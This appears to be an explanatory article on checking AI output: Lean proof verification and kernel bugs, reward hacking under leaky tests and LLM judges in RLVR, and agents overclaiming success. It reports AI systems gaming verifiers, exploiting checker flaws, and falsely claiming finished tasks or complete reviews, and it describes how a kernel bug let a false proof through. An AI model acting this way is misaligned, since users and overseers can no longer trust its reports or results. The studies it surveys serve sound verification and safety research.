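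According to the post, the best evidence that Axiom's statement is correct is that Axiom's code proves it. If Tau Ceti defined one sporadic group wrongly, the real group would probably be missing from the list, the theorem would be false, and no valid proof could exist. The same reasoning protects against the bad version of Fermat's theorem, but it applies only to mistakes that make a statement false. If a definition were so loose that it covered groups it shouldn't, the theorem would be weaker and easier to prove, and the proof would not reveal the mistake. A person still has to check the definitions for mistakes of that kind.

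In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (2026), Avigad, Buzzard and five other formalization experts support a large, coordinated effort to put mathematics into Lean, but they warn that doing it badly would more likely cause "lasting damage" than merely waste resources. This risk is one reason to worry about speed.

### From code that compiles to a valid proof

The post's second question is whether the code compiles. In December 2025 Jason Rute remarked on Lean Zulip (2025), the Lean community's chat forum, that AI-written proofs often didn't compile. Checking this for very large proofs takes powerful hardware. When Anthropic asked the post's author to look at its 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the author's computer soon ran out of memory. The author would not comment on the proof until Anthropic lent them a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory,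 on which the proof compiled.

The third is whether the code proves the theorem as stated, since code can build successfully even if it adds an axiom or proves a slightly different statement. Lean's manual recommends a tool called comparator for this. Someone writes a short "challenge" file that states the theorem and leaves the proof blank, and the tool checks that the submitted code proves exactly that statement using only permitted axioms. People then need to read only the challenge file and the definitions it uses.

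The last question is whether the proof exploits a bug in the kernel. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a "disproof", produced with AI assistance, of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about sequences of whole numbers. The official kernel accepted it. In *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, Lean's chief architect, de Moura (2026), explains what went wrong.

The bug concerned nested inductive types, which are data types that contain themselves inside another type, such as a tree that holds a list of smaller trees. If such a type had a parameter that its contents never used, the kernel dropped the parameter without checking it. Someone could put a meaningless expression there and use it to prove "False", from which every other statement follows. Lean would normally have caught the expression before it reached the kernel, but code can also send a definition straight to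 the kernel. On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of False and reported it, and Lean's developers had a fix within an hour.

The disproof also passed a week-old version of nanoda, a separate kernel written in another language. Nanoda did check the spot that the official kernel missed, but this version had an unrelated bug that let the disproof's expression through. Nanoda's developers had already fixed the bug. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence but couldn't rule out that the AI model had seen the report of the nanoda bug.

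If two kernels each missed one bad proof in a thousand at random, both would miss the same one only once in a million. That calculation fails when someone searches for a proof that gets past both, as it would for any check that someone optimizes against. De Moura still concludes that a second kernel helps, because this proof needed two different bugs and an up-to-date nanoda would have rejected it. An OpenAI employee then used an AI specialized in cybersecurity to look for other mistakes in the official kernel, and nanoda caught every one the AI found.

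By October, de Moura (2026) had announced in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that Lean would come with four additional kernels and a command that runs a proof through all of them. One of the four, con-leche, has a formal proof that it can't accept a contradiction, provided the set theory behind it is consistent. Claude wrote con-leche and the proof under the close supervision of Joachim Breitner, a Lean developer. Relying on this proof is somewhat circular because the official kernel checked it, and a fault in Lean's compiler could still affect con-leche when it runs. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into another language, Rust, and to prove that the Rust version follows the same algorithm.

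Bugs outside the kernel can also mislead users. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Ilunga, 2026) uses a fault in how Lean splits up text to give a nonsensical few-line proof the blue marks that normally mean "checked". The trick worked in every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1.

So far the danger from AI systems themselves seems mostly theoretical. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) reports not having seen an AI agent try to exploit a Lean bug unless asked to. Xena Project says that for many of OpenAI's papers nobody has yet answered all four questions, but it has no reason to expect failures.

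### The Riemann hypothesis

Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, made a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis with Claude and released it on 20 November 2026. The proof is 17 million lines long, and people answered all four questions about it within a day. On 21 November, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that both the statement and the proof are correct.

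The statement was the easy part because it already existed. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had published a formal version as part of their work on Mathlib, more than a year before anyone had a proof. In ordinary notation, Mathlib's version is

$$\zeta(s) = 0,\quad s \notin \{-2, -4, -6, \dots\},\quad s \neq 1 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \operatorname{Re}(s) = \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

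That is, apart from the known zeros at the negative even numbers, every zero of the zeta function has real part one half. The condition *s* ≠ 1 is there because the function has no true value at 1, but Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere. Experts in Lean and number theory had examined this definition, and nobody could have adjusted it to suit Alpöge's proof. With Lech's conjecture, by contrast, the statement in the code came with the proof, and readers had to discover that it was a different result.

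To check that Alpöge's code proved this statement and not a similar one, the community wrote a challenge file that imported only Mathlib. Two independent tools confirmed that the statements matched. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, also confirmed that the Mathlib files used were byte-for-byte identical to the official ones and that the proof relied only on the three standard axioms.

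Dozens of people compiled the code, and several kernels then checked an exported copy of the finished proof. The copy is plain data, so malicious code in the original files could not interfere with the check. This precaution was sensible because Alpöge's proof used Lean 4.33.1, one of the versions in which Ilunga's trick produced false check marks.

The speed is less surprising given how little anyone had to read. A person reading one line per second without sleep would need more than six months to read 17 million lines, and would understand very little. Checking a proof with a kernel doesn't require understanding the argument as a whole, and much of the work can run in parallel.

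| Check on 20 November | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Compiling all 175,187 modules | No errors | Finished at 16:43 UTC |
| nanoda on the exported proof | Accepted | 28 minutes on 80 threads |
| con-leche on the exported proof | Accepted | 3 minutes 15 seconds on 64 threads |
| lean4lean on every module | Accepted | Finished at about 21:55 UTC |

Some runs did not produce a verdict at first. Lean4lean, another kernel, reached its time limit on five modules and accepted them once Sutherland raised the limit. The versions of con-leche and its Rust translation that came with the latest Lean could not check the proof because they did not support one type of data in it, so Sutherland had to use a newer con-leche. He recorded these cases as "declined" rather than "rejected", much like the "unresolved" label for citations.

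Alpöge's proof also faced stronger checks than it would have in June, because the summer's bugs had prompted the community to improve them. Breitner began the work that led to con-leche in late July, when people were finding faults in several kernels, and had only just finished it when the proof appeared.

The release also contains theorems about Dirichlet L-functions, a family of functions related to zeta. *The Twenty Lines*, a page on the AI-written website Artificial Wasteland, points out that Mathlib supplies the statement about zeta, but the release supplies three statements about L-functions, so readers had more to check. Some of these functions have zeros with real part exactly 0, which the statement excludes with a strict inequality. If it said "at least 0" instead of "greater than 0", it would be false. A valid proof rules out that error, but only a reader can confirm that the statement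 is as strong as mathematicians want.

The proof settles the Riemann hypothesis but explains little to a human reader. The Lean and Mathlib communities say they look forward to the work of explaining its new ideas. Any explanation in prose will be a separate text that Lean can't check for errors. This problem had come up two months earlier with a different proof.

### Navier–Stokes: the theorem and the prose

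The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. One of the Clay Mathematics Institute's million-dollar problems is to determine whether their solutions can "blow up", meaning that the speed becomes infinite somewhere after a finite time. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that they can and released a Lean proof at the same time. Cook (2026) stressed the Lean release the next day in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*.

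One dispute was about whether OpenAI had solved the right problem. The official wording lets solvers add an external force to the fluid, and OpenAI's proof uses a very contrived force. Most experts wanted to know about blow-up without any force. Howlett reports in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* that three mathematicians soon proved that OpenAI's method can never settle that case. The mathematician Luis Silvestre told Howlett that the Clay problem "is settled" but that the main problem is not. So a formal statement can match a paper, and even the official wording of a prize, without covering the question most people in the field want answered.

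The other dispute concerns the written proof. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, compared OpenAI's paper with its Lean code and found that the two argue differently in places. They accept that Lean shows the theorem is correct, and they say they make no claim about whether the written proof is right. They argue that Lean's acceptance gives no assurance about the written proof, so other mathematicians should review it like any other paper.

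They begin with a school-level example. Take the claim that

$$x^3 - x^2 - x + 1 \geq 0 \quad \text{for } x \geq -1.$$

This is true because the left side equals (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1). Bastounis and colleagues gave an OpenAI model a bad proof that used (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)² and asked it to translate the proof into Lean. The model returned a valid Lean proof with the correct factors. Someone who saw only that the "translation" had passed could easily have believed the original argument was sound.

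Their first example from the Navier–Stokes paper is Lemma 8.6. It concerns a smooth function *F* of two periodic variables and an operation *N*, which takes the derivative of a function in a fixed direction. The lemma says how many derivatives of *F* one must control in order to control *m* derivatives of *N*⁻¹*F*, the function one gets by undoing *N*. The paper says *m* + 4, but the closest Lean theorem needs *m* + 5:

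$$\text{Paper: } \|N^{-1}F\|_{C^m} \leq C_m \|F\|_{C^{m+4}} \qquad \text{Lean: } \|N^{-1}F\|_{C^m} \leq K_m \|F\|_{C^{m+5}}$$

The difference comes from how each proof adds up waves. *F* can be written as a sum of waves with frequencies *k*. If *r* derivatives of *F* are bounded, the size of each wave falls at least as fast as |*k*|<sup>−*r*</sup>. Taking *m* derivatives multiplies that size by up to |*k*|<sup>*m*</sup>, and undoing *N* multiplies it by at most one more factor of |*k*|. With *r* = *m* + 4, the terms shrink like |*k*|<sup>−3</sup>, which is fast enough because in two dimensions the sum is finite whenever the exponent is below −2. The Lean proof makes the terms shrink like |*k*|<sup>−4</sup>, which requires one more derivative.

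The paper's version of this step therefore looks correct, given the bound it uses for undoing *N*. The weaker Lean version probably doesn't harm the main theorem, since a smooth function has derivatives of every order. But Lean did not check the paper's estimate, so a mathematician who used it for a problem in which *F* had only *m* + 4 derivatives would be relying only on the paper's written argument.

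In the second example, the difference is larger. The paper bounds the effect of pressure near the edge of a large region using one measure of the velocity. The Lean bound also involves the velocity's gradient and does not imply the paper's bound. The paper relies on a cited theorem about Riesz transforms, which it uses to recover pressure from velocity. The Lean proof instead combines an easier fact about the same transforms with an inequality that introduces the gradient. Both bounds serve the same purpose in the larger proof.

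Bastounis and colleagues asked an OpenAI model to look for both discrepancies and checked its answers by hand against the paper and the code. The model took about three minutes each time, although the prompts had told it which passages worried the researchers. Checking by hand took much longer. A language model seems useful for this kind of search, because a person can confirm each mismatch it reports. A report of no mismatches would be much weaker evidence, since the model could have missed some.

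Bastounis and colleagues describe a loop in which the AI system revises its Lean code, using the written proof as a guide, until the kernel accepts it. The mismatches arise because this loop does not reward staying close to the written proof. When the written proof is wrong, the system has to depart from it to succeed. This is good for establishing theorems, and it becomes a problem only when readers take the kernel's acceptance of the code as confirmation that the written proof is also correct.

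Bastounis and colleagues also argue that faithful translation is harder than the halting problem (deciding whether an arbitrary program will ever stop), which no computer can solve, because resolving ambiguities in mathematical prose can depend on problems that hard. This result covers all possible texts, so it rules out a perfect general translator, but specialists can still compare one paper with one Lean proof line by line, as Bastounis and colleagues did. Having an AI translate the Lean proof back into English doesn't help, since someone would then have to check that translation.

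OpenAI does not appear to have replied. In its code repository, it describes the Lean files as formalizations of "the results presented in" the paper. That description is accurate for the main theorem, and OpenAI doesn't claim there that the files follow the paper's argument. But a reader could reasonably take the description to include Lemma 8.6, which is also a result in the paper.

Authors can avoid this misunderstanding with a sentence or two. *Quantitative global regularity for Navier–Stokes equations with odd viscosity* (2026) states that Lean has verified its theorem but that the formal proof "does not check" the written one, and that the two differ at some steps. Readers then know that the theorem is safe to use, but that to reuse an intermediate estimate they should take it from the Lean code or check the written argument first.

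## Coding models rewarded by automated tests

An AI system that revises its Lean code until the kernel accepts it produces a valid proof, because the kernel checks every step. Developers train coding models in a similar loop, with automated tests in place of the kernel. But tests check a program only on the inputs they include, so this training sometimes rewards wrong programs. It can also make wrong programs more common, depending on the kind of mistake the tests miss.

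### A test suite as a reward

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) for code, the model writes several programs for the same exercise, and a computer runs each one against the exercise's tests. A program earns a reward of 1 if it passes them all and 0 otherwise. A widely used algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), then compares each reward with the group's average and makes the model more likely to write programs like those that scored above it.

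Suppose the exercise asks for a function that recognises leap years, and the model writes this:

```
def is_leap(year):
    return year % 4 == 0
```

The leap-year exercise has three tests, which expect "true" for 2024, "false" for 2023 and "true" for 2000. The function passes all three but incorrectly returns "true" for 1900, because a year divisible by 100 is a leap year only if it is also divisible by 400. The tests show exactly whether the function is correct for those three years, but not for any other year. Because they give the same result every time, training rewards this mistake whenever the model makes it.

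### How many accepted programs are correct

Let *p* be the share of candidate programs that are correct, *t* the rate at which correct ones pass and *f* the rate at which wrong ones pass, which is the false acceptance rate. Out of all candidates, a share *tp* is correct and passes, and a share *f*(1 − *p*) is wrong and passes. The precision, or share of accepted programs that are correct, is therefore

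$$\frac{tp}{tp + f(1-p)}.$$

With *p* = 0.2, *t* = 0.95 and *f* = 0.1, the share of accepted programs that are correct is 0.19/(0.19 + 0.08), or about 70%. The tests reject nine in ten wrong programs, but wrong programs are four times as common as correct ones, so about 30% of the accepted programs are still wrong.

Drawing more candidates does not raise the precision. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives the chance that a system ends up with a correct answer if it draws *N* candidates and submits a random one of those that pass:

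$$S_N = \frac{tp}{tp + f(1-p)}\left(1 - (1-a)^N\right),$$

where *a* = *tp* + *f*(1 − *p*) is the chance that any one candidate passes, here 0.27.

| Candidates drawn | At least one is correct | The submitted one is correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 19% |
| 5 | 67% | 56% |
| 10 | 89% | 67% |
| 100 | Almost 100% | 70% |

Generating more candidates raises the chance that at least one passes, but does not change the chance that a passing candidate is wrong. Better tests reduce that chance, and halving *f* to 0.05 would raise the precision to 83%.

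The false acceptance rate also depends on which model wrote the programs. On HumanEval, a set of Python exercises, Iyengar finds that the original tests accept 1.5% of the wrong programs written by Vicuna-7B, a weak early model, and 31% of those written by GPT-4o. The stronger model's mistakes are probably subtler, like the errors that Zhu and colleagues found harder to spot in more accurate models. GPT-4o also makes fewer mistakes, so its accepted programs may still be more reliable overall. But if only a fifth of its programs for an exercise were correct, a false acceptance rate of 31% would mean that only 43% of the accepted programs were correct. Developers therefore need to measure this rate again whenever they change the model.

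### An experiment with leaky tests

The precision formula shows how much of the reward goes to wrong programs, but not what a model learns from it. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) tested this in a preregistered experiment, fixing the main analysis before the data existed.

Zhang trained a small model (Qwen2.5-Coder, with 1.5 billion parameters) in two ways on 250 short Python exercises from the MBPP benchmark. In one version, the reward came from the original tests, about three per exercise. In the other, about 105 automatically generated tests per exercise replaced the originals. Zhang ran each version five times, with 400 training steps per run, then scored both on 292 new exercises using the larger kind of test suite.

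The main result was null: models trained on the larger suites did better by only 0.20 percentage points, with a 90% interval from −0.42 to 0.74. Zhang had decided in advance to accept a loss below 1.5 points, and the upper bound was about half that. The average effect also stayed within this margin in two other model families. This doesn't show that leaky tests are harmless, because training improved the first model by only 1.6 to 2.9 points in total, and a loss at the upper bound would be between a quarter and a half of that gain.

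The leaky tests inflated the reward by 8.37 points relative to the larger suites, so a developer who watched only the training reward would have overestimated the model. About 15% of the programs they rewarded failed the extra tests. In an exploratory audit of all 2,821 such programs, Zhang confirmed that about 48% were wrong (95% interval 36% to 61%). The rest often failed because the extra tests rejected correct code or used inputs that the exercise didn't allow. So roughly 7% of all rewarded programs were confirmed to be wrong.

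These false passes did not become more common during training, and the untrained models already made most of the same mistakes. GRPO compares programs within a group, which helps explain this. When a group contains a correct program and a wrong one that passes, both earn the same reward, so training does not favour the wrong one. In about 12% of the groups where any program passed, every passing program was wrong, so only errors were rewarded. False passes did not become more common in longer runs of 800 steps in the other two families either, although in one of them the analysis would probably have missed a rise of four points.

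The false passes were concentrated in a few exercises, and an audit that took little compute could predict which. Before training, Zhang drew 16 programs per exercise from the untrained model and measured how many of those that passed the original tests failed the extra ones. This figure had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the share of false passes during training. On the 77 exercises the audit flagged, 46% of rewarded programs were false passes, compared with 2% on the others. Repairing the 18 worst test suites would remove about half of the false passes.

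Zhang also examined whether an LLM judge could read the code and find mistakes that the tests missed. DeepSeek-V4-Pro separated the small models' false passes from correct programs well, with an AUC of about 0.89, but scored only 0.62 on programs it had written itself. A second judge, MiMo-v2.5-Pro, scored 0.79 and 0.64. The scores hardly changed when the two judged each other's programs, so the low scores probably weren't just due to leniency towards their own work. Such a judge may be useful for supervising a much weaker model, but much less so for one as capable as itself.

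### When reward rises and correctness falls

In Zhang's experiment, reward and correctness rose together. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, work out when they separate. Let *R* be the share of outputs that pass, which is also the average reward, and let *w* be the share of passing outputs that are wrong. If the checker never rejects a correct output, the share of all outputs that are correct is *R*(1 − *w*). With a dot for the rate of change during training, correctness falls while reward rises whenever

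$$R\,\dot{w} > (1-w)\,\dot{R}.$$

The left side is the correctness lost as more of the passing outputs are wrong, and the right side is the correctness gained as more outputs pass. For example, if the pass rate rises from 50% to 60% while the share of passing outputs that are wrong rises from 20% to 40%, the share of all outputs that are correct falls from 40% to 36%. Zhang's runs did not meet this condition because *w* stayed at about 15%.

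*w* can grow for two reasons. First, wrong outputs that already pass often contribute more to each training update, so errors can reinforce themselves. Second, an update that favors correct outputs over rejected ones may, as a side effect, increase accepted errors even more. This side effect can also work in the opposite direction and limit errors.

Moya and colleagues demonstrated the problem with a small language model that had to replace a sequence of digits according to given rules. The checker tested only the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint that was wrong except for those two. After training, 99.4% of answers to new prompts passed, but only 2.2% were correct. The model could pass by copying the hint, which made the checker's flaw unusually easy to find, so the figures are weak evidence of how often this happens in practice.

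Moya and colleagues also prove that no amount of data from the same checker can reveal the problem, because the training record contains only the checker's verdicts and looks the same whether the accepted answers are right or wrong. Separate information about correctness is needed. When the researchers audited a random quarter of the accepted answers and used the results to correct the training, 95.2% of answers were correct, compared with 97.2% under full auditing. Partial auditing can therefore be very effective, provided that the audits determine whether answers are actually correct and the model can't tell which answers will be audited.

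### Accepting too much and rejecting too much

The condition above assumes that the checker never rejects a correct answer, but real checkers reject some correct answers when they are too strict and accept some wrong ones when they are too lenient. In the precision formula, if *f* is zero, every accepted answer is correct however low *t* is.

Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, compared the two errors in training. Their model had to explain the decisions of an access policy, a set of rules that allows or blocks requests, rather than write code. Each request has ten features, with only 124,416 possible combinations, so a program can compute exactly which features settled a decision. A perfect explanation cites those features and no others. The researchers trained a model with 4 billion parameters on either the exact score or one of several flawed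 versions. The exact score, which they recorded throughout training, started at 0.731.

| Checker that supplied the reward | Exact score after training (one or two runs) |
|---|---|
| Exact | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Asks only whether the cited features are enough to settle the decision | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Counts relevant features cited and ignores irrelevant ones | 0.692 |
| Looks only at whether the decision is right | 0.714 |
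| Misreads each feature at random 15% of the time | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Uses a policy with one rule missing | 0.875, 0.840 |
| LLM judge reads which features the model cited | 0.865 |

The checkers in the second and third rows overrate explanations that cite too many features, so the model learned to cite about eight when three would have been enough. In one run, the second checker gave the explanations an average score of 0.94, while their exact score had fallen to 0.667. The checker that looked only at the decision gave almost every answer full reward, so the model learned nothing from 137 of the 150 training steps.

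To compare the two errors fairly, Arunkumar and colleagues measured how often each checker preferred the worse of two explanations, and adjusted for steps in which the model learned nothing. At the same rate of ranking errors, checkers that overrated explanations did 2.3 times as much damage as those that underrated them. A replication on other software gave a ratio of 3.2, but the interval ran from 1.0 to 10.5. The amount of damage did not replicate. The checker in the second row caused a loss of 0.218 points in the original runs but 0.017 to 0.096 in ten replication runs, and the researchers could not explain the difference.

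Despite the ratio, a checker that underrates answers can still do damage. The one with 15% random misreadings did about as much total damage as the worst of the lenient checkers. Four of the seven runs with underrating checkers also used random misreadings, so the contrast may partly reflect whether a model can exploit the checker's errors. The LLM judge did no measurable harm in its single run. It slightly underrated explanations but usually ranked them correctly.

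False rejections are common in mathematics, where a checker compares the model's final answer with a known one. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) rewrote 4,990 correct answers without changing their meaning and ran them through four checkers. The most accurate checker accepted 95.2% of the rewritten answers, and the least accurate accepted 53.8%. Most rejections came from formatting, not difficult mathematics. For one checker, spaces and punctuation, such as a full stop after the answer, accounted for 93.0% of the failures. Two settings of the same software disagreed on half of the answers. One checker also allowed an error of 0.01%, so it falsely accepted 10,001 when the answer was 10,000, and accepted answers that were off by one for every larger number.

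Xin chose the rewrites, so these rates don't show how often a checker rejects answers that models actually give. Xin also trained no models. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports more direct evidence. In one audit of 226,000 answers that a checker had rejected, 38.5% were correct. Counting such wrongly rejected answers as correct during training raised final accuracy modestly, from 51.8% to 54.5%.

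Software tests can reject correct programs and accept incorrect ones. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) reports that 93 developers reviewed 1,699 tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software repairs, and flagged 61.1% because their tests might reject valid solutions. The benchmark's maintainers chose 500 of the tasks that passed the review, but a later audit found that 26 of these (5.2%) still had tests that accepted wrong repairs. Gupta and Joshi report that, in a sample of the same 500 tasks, an automated search found a wrong repair that passed the tests for 18.4% of tasks with one attempt and 28.5% with repeated attempts. The number of flaws found depends on how thorough the search is, and a long training run tries a very large number of programs.

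### Paying for claims that no one certifies

A single failing input proves that a program is wrong, but passing tests can't prove that it is right. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) studies what happens when a model is rewarded for both claims. The model looks at a Python function and answers either "buggy", with an input on which the function fails, or "correct", with no evidence. A program checks the input and gives a reward of *r* if it exposes a bug. The answer "correct" receives a reward of *b* without any check.

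On a buggy program, the false answer "correct" earns *b* every time. An honest answer earns *r* only if the model's input works, which happens with some probability *v*. Honesty therefore pays better when

$$\frac{v\,r}{b} > 1.$$

Before this training, one of the two coding models found a working input in 73.5% of its attempts, so the reward for the checked answer had to be at least 1.36 times the reward for the unchecked one.

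| Value of *vr*/*b* | What happened to the two coding models |
|---|---|
| 0.95 | They almost stopped reporting bugs |
| 1.25 | Bug reports fell nearly to zero, then began to recover |
| 2 | They reported bugs and still called 79% and 78% of correct programs correct |
| 3 | They caught 93% and 87% of buggy programs, but called only 45% and 52% of correct programs correct |

At a ratio of 1.25, the models reported fewer bugs because half of the programs were correct. Training rightly taught the models to answer "correct" on those programs, but they began to give the same answer on buggy ones. At a ratio of 3, they instead began to extend the answer "buggy" to correct programs. There was one run per model at each setting, so the exact figures are uncertain.

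Checking answers can also improve the model. In logic puzzles with the same kind of reward, Bottman and Oblomkov compared real checking with a lottery that rewarded honest answers at random, at the model's initial success rate. With the ratio at 0.95, all four runs with real checks recovered, while all four lottery runs collapsed. Only the real checks rewarded valid evidence, so the model got better at producing it, which made honest answers more rewarding. The collapsed models stopped reporting the difference between the two kinds of puzzle, but a simple classifier could still detect it from their internal activations.

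Bottman and Oblomkov deliberately left claims of "correct" unchecked, although they had tests that could have caught the bugs. Developers usually run tests, which limits the problem to bugs that the tests miss. But the same incentive exists wherever a model is rewarded for an unverified statement, such as an agent's claim that it has finished a task. In these experiments, exact checks on one kind of claim reduced false claims of the other kind only if the reward for the checked claim was large enough.

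### Rubrics scored by an LLM judge

Medical advice and scientific explanations have no test suite. Developers can instead write a rubric, a list of weighted criteria for each question, and have an LLM judge decide which criteria an answer meets. The resulting reward resembles a set of pass-or-fail checks, but each result depends on the LLM's judgment.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model using either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). Before training, the weak judge wrongly gave credit in 10.3% of its verdicts on medical criteria, and the strong judge did so in 4.8%. As training went on, the researchers checked the criteria that the judge had newly begun to credit and counted a credit as wrong if three stronger models all rejected it.

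| Field and judge | Share of new credits that were wrong |
|---|---|
| Medicine, weak judge | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| Medicine, strong judge | Stayed between 15% and 21% |
| Science, weak judge | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Science, strong judge | Stayed between 19% and 28% |

Both judges made the same kinds of mistake, such as crediting answers that met only part of a criterion or were merely on the right topic. A model can learn to produce such answers for almost any question, whereas a gap in one exercise's tests helps it only on that exercise. This may be part of why Zhang's false passes did not grow. The experiments also differ in model size, task and length of training, so the comparison is only suggestive.

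A better judge didn't fix the flaws in the rubric. After a model had medical training with the strong judge, the three stronger models preferred its answers to the untrained model's on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubric. Without the rubric, they preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4%. The trained model's answers were more complete, but also longer, less relevant and less accurate. About 90% of the rubric's weight rewarded answers for including something, and only about 9% penalised errors or other unwanted content, so even a judge that applied every criterion perfectly would not have checked for most possible faults. The result resembles how training on human approval rewards persuasive answers, but the three stronger models are themselves proxies, and Mahmoud and colleagues ran each main configuration only once.

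### How much error training tolerates

Much of the evidence on checker errors is more reassuring. In the precision formula's notation, a correct answer earns *t* on average and a wrong one earns *f*. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, so the average learning signal depends on *t* − *f*, which is 0.85 in the example above. Random errors reduce this difference and slow learning, but they don't reverse the direction of learning unless *f* is larger than *t*.

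Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which Qwen2.5-7B scored 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark after training with rewards reversed on 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. In another experiment, the best validation score stayed within 2 points of the error-free run when up to 15% of rewards were reversed for whole groups of answers. But tolerance for reversed rewards varies widely. A Llama model collapsed when 30% of rewards were reversed, and reversing 10% of rewards for individual answers lowered the score by 3.0 to 4.7 points.

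Errors that a model can trigger are much more dangerous. In a controlled arithmetic experiment covered by the survey, researchers made the checker accept any answer that contained a particular word, and accuracy ended at 0.6% instead of 85.6%. When a similar flaw worked only half the time, the model did not exploit it. Some flaws of this kind made accuracy level off too early instead of collapsing. In those cases, using a trusted checker at every tenth step let the model keep learning, though more slowly. Preventing collapse required a trusted checker at every second step. A low error rate before training is weak evidence of safety, because training can make a rare error common.

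For random errors, it is less clear whether false acceptances or false rejections do more harm. One coding experiment in the survey found that false acceptances did more harm when *t* − *f* was the same. Arunkumar and colleagues cite an arithmetic experiment that found the opposite.

The evidence for tolerance also comes from a narrow set of models. Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family, and few trained a model with more than 32 billion parameters. In one of these studies, random rewards improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 21.4 points on the same mathematics benchmark, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Other model families improved little or got worse. One possible reason is that Qwen2.5-Math had already seen many of the benchmark's questions. If a model can improve that much when the reward contains no information, its improvement under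 a faulty checker is poor evidence that the checker is good enough.

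## Agents that may report success only after a check

Someone watching an AI agent work may notice if it wrongly reports that it has finished a task, but when the agent works unattended, its report may be all the user sees. *MIRAGE-Bench* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that had to message two colleagues about their passwords. After writing to Mike, it tried to open a chat with Mark, but the click failed and Mike's chat stayed on the screen. The agent continued as if the click had worked and sent Mark's password to Mike. Checking whose chat was open would have prevented this.

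### How often agents report work they haven't done

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) compared agents' closing messages with the outcome in 9,876 customer-service conversations from τ²-bench. Of the 1,730 conversations in which the agent failed, it claimed success in 616, or 36%. The rate was 45% for airline tasks and 47% for retail, but only 3% for telecom, where the simulated customer could also check the result. Telecom was the only domain of that kind, so something else about it may explain the low rate. LLM judges were poor at spotting the false claims (the best had an AUC of 0.65) and tended to treat a confident closing message as evidence that the agent had done the work.

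Robots' software also reports success on tasks it has failed. In *CodeActionBench* (2026), three agent set-ups did this on 15.0%, 26.8% and 34.2% of their failed manipulation tasks.

In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to review collections of files, such as the code of a billing service. They used the record of each agent's actions to see which files it had opened, and an LLM judge to decide what its report claimed. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent missed at least one file completely, even though a file counted as read if the agent saw a single distinctive line from it. The agent claimed to have covered everything in 52.8% of these incomplete reviews and didn't mention the gap in another 27.5%.

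Agents that wrongly claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the defects the researchers had planted, compared with 32.4% for agents that had looked at every file. Agents that admitted to gaps missed even more (76.8%), but their users knew the review was incomplete.

Developers now measure this behaviour too. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports how often, during training, a model's final account of its work contradicted what it had done. On comparable tasks, the rate was 0.59% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.18% for Mythos 5.1. Claude Fable 5's rate over its whole training was 0.20%, but in the tests by Smyth and colleagues it falsely claimed a complete review in 39% of runs. Anthropic's classifier flags only clear-cut cases, and Smyth and colleagues chose long, demanding reviews because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour, so neither figure is a general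 rate for the model.

In June 2026, Anthropic reported a harder test, in which models had to summarise coding work that had visibly failed. The test used transcripts where the original model had misled the user. Earlier Claude models left out the failures more than half the time. Mythos 5 left them out much less often, though slightly more often than Opus 4.8.

Training seems to reduce the problem without removing it. According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI rewarded its o3 model for admitting failure on impossible tasks, but the later GPT-5.6 models still gave misleading reports on 93.6% of their incomplete reviews.

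### How Goal-Autopilot works

Another approach is to take the decision to report success away from the model. Deng (2026), in *Goal-Autopilot*, describes a system called Autopilot that does this in five steps:

1. A language model turns the user's goal into a plan, in which every step has an exact check that a computer can run.
2. An audit compares the plan with the goal and refuses to start if the plan seems to leave something out.
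3. A scheduler opens a fresh session with the model, which reads the plan and the progress so far from a file, does one piece of work and runs the check for that step.
4. If the check passes, the system moves to the next step. If it keeps failing, the system stops and records the failure, which Deng calls an honest stall.
5. The system reports "done" only when every check along the way has run and passed.

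Deng proves that such a system never reports a false success if three conditions hold. Let *G* be the statement that the goal has been achieved, and *g<sub>s</sub>* the condition that step *s* is supposed to establish.

- *Soundness:* if the check for step *s* passes, then *g<sub>s</sub>* is true.
- *Enforcement:* the system can reach "done" only along a path on which every check has run and passed.
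- *Coverage:* the conditions on that path together imply the goal,

$$\bigwedge_{s \,\in\, \text{path}} g_s \;\Longrightarrow\; G.$$

Suppose a run ends in "done". Enforcement guarantees that every check on its path ran and passed. Every *g<sub>s</sub>* is then true by soundness, and *G* is true by coverage. The proof doesn't depend on the model's confidence. A check that wrongly rejects good work can only make the system stop, so it can't cause a false success.

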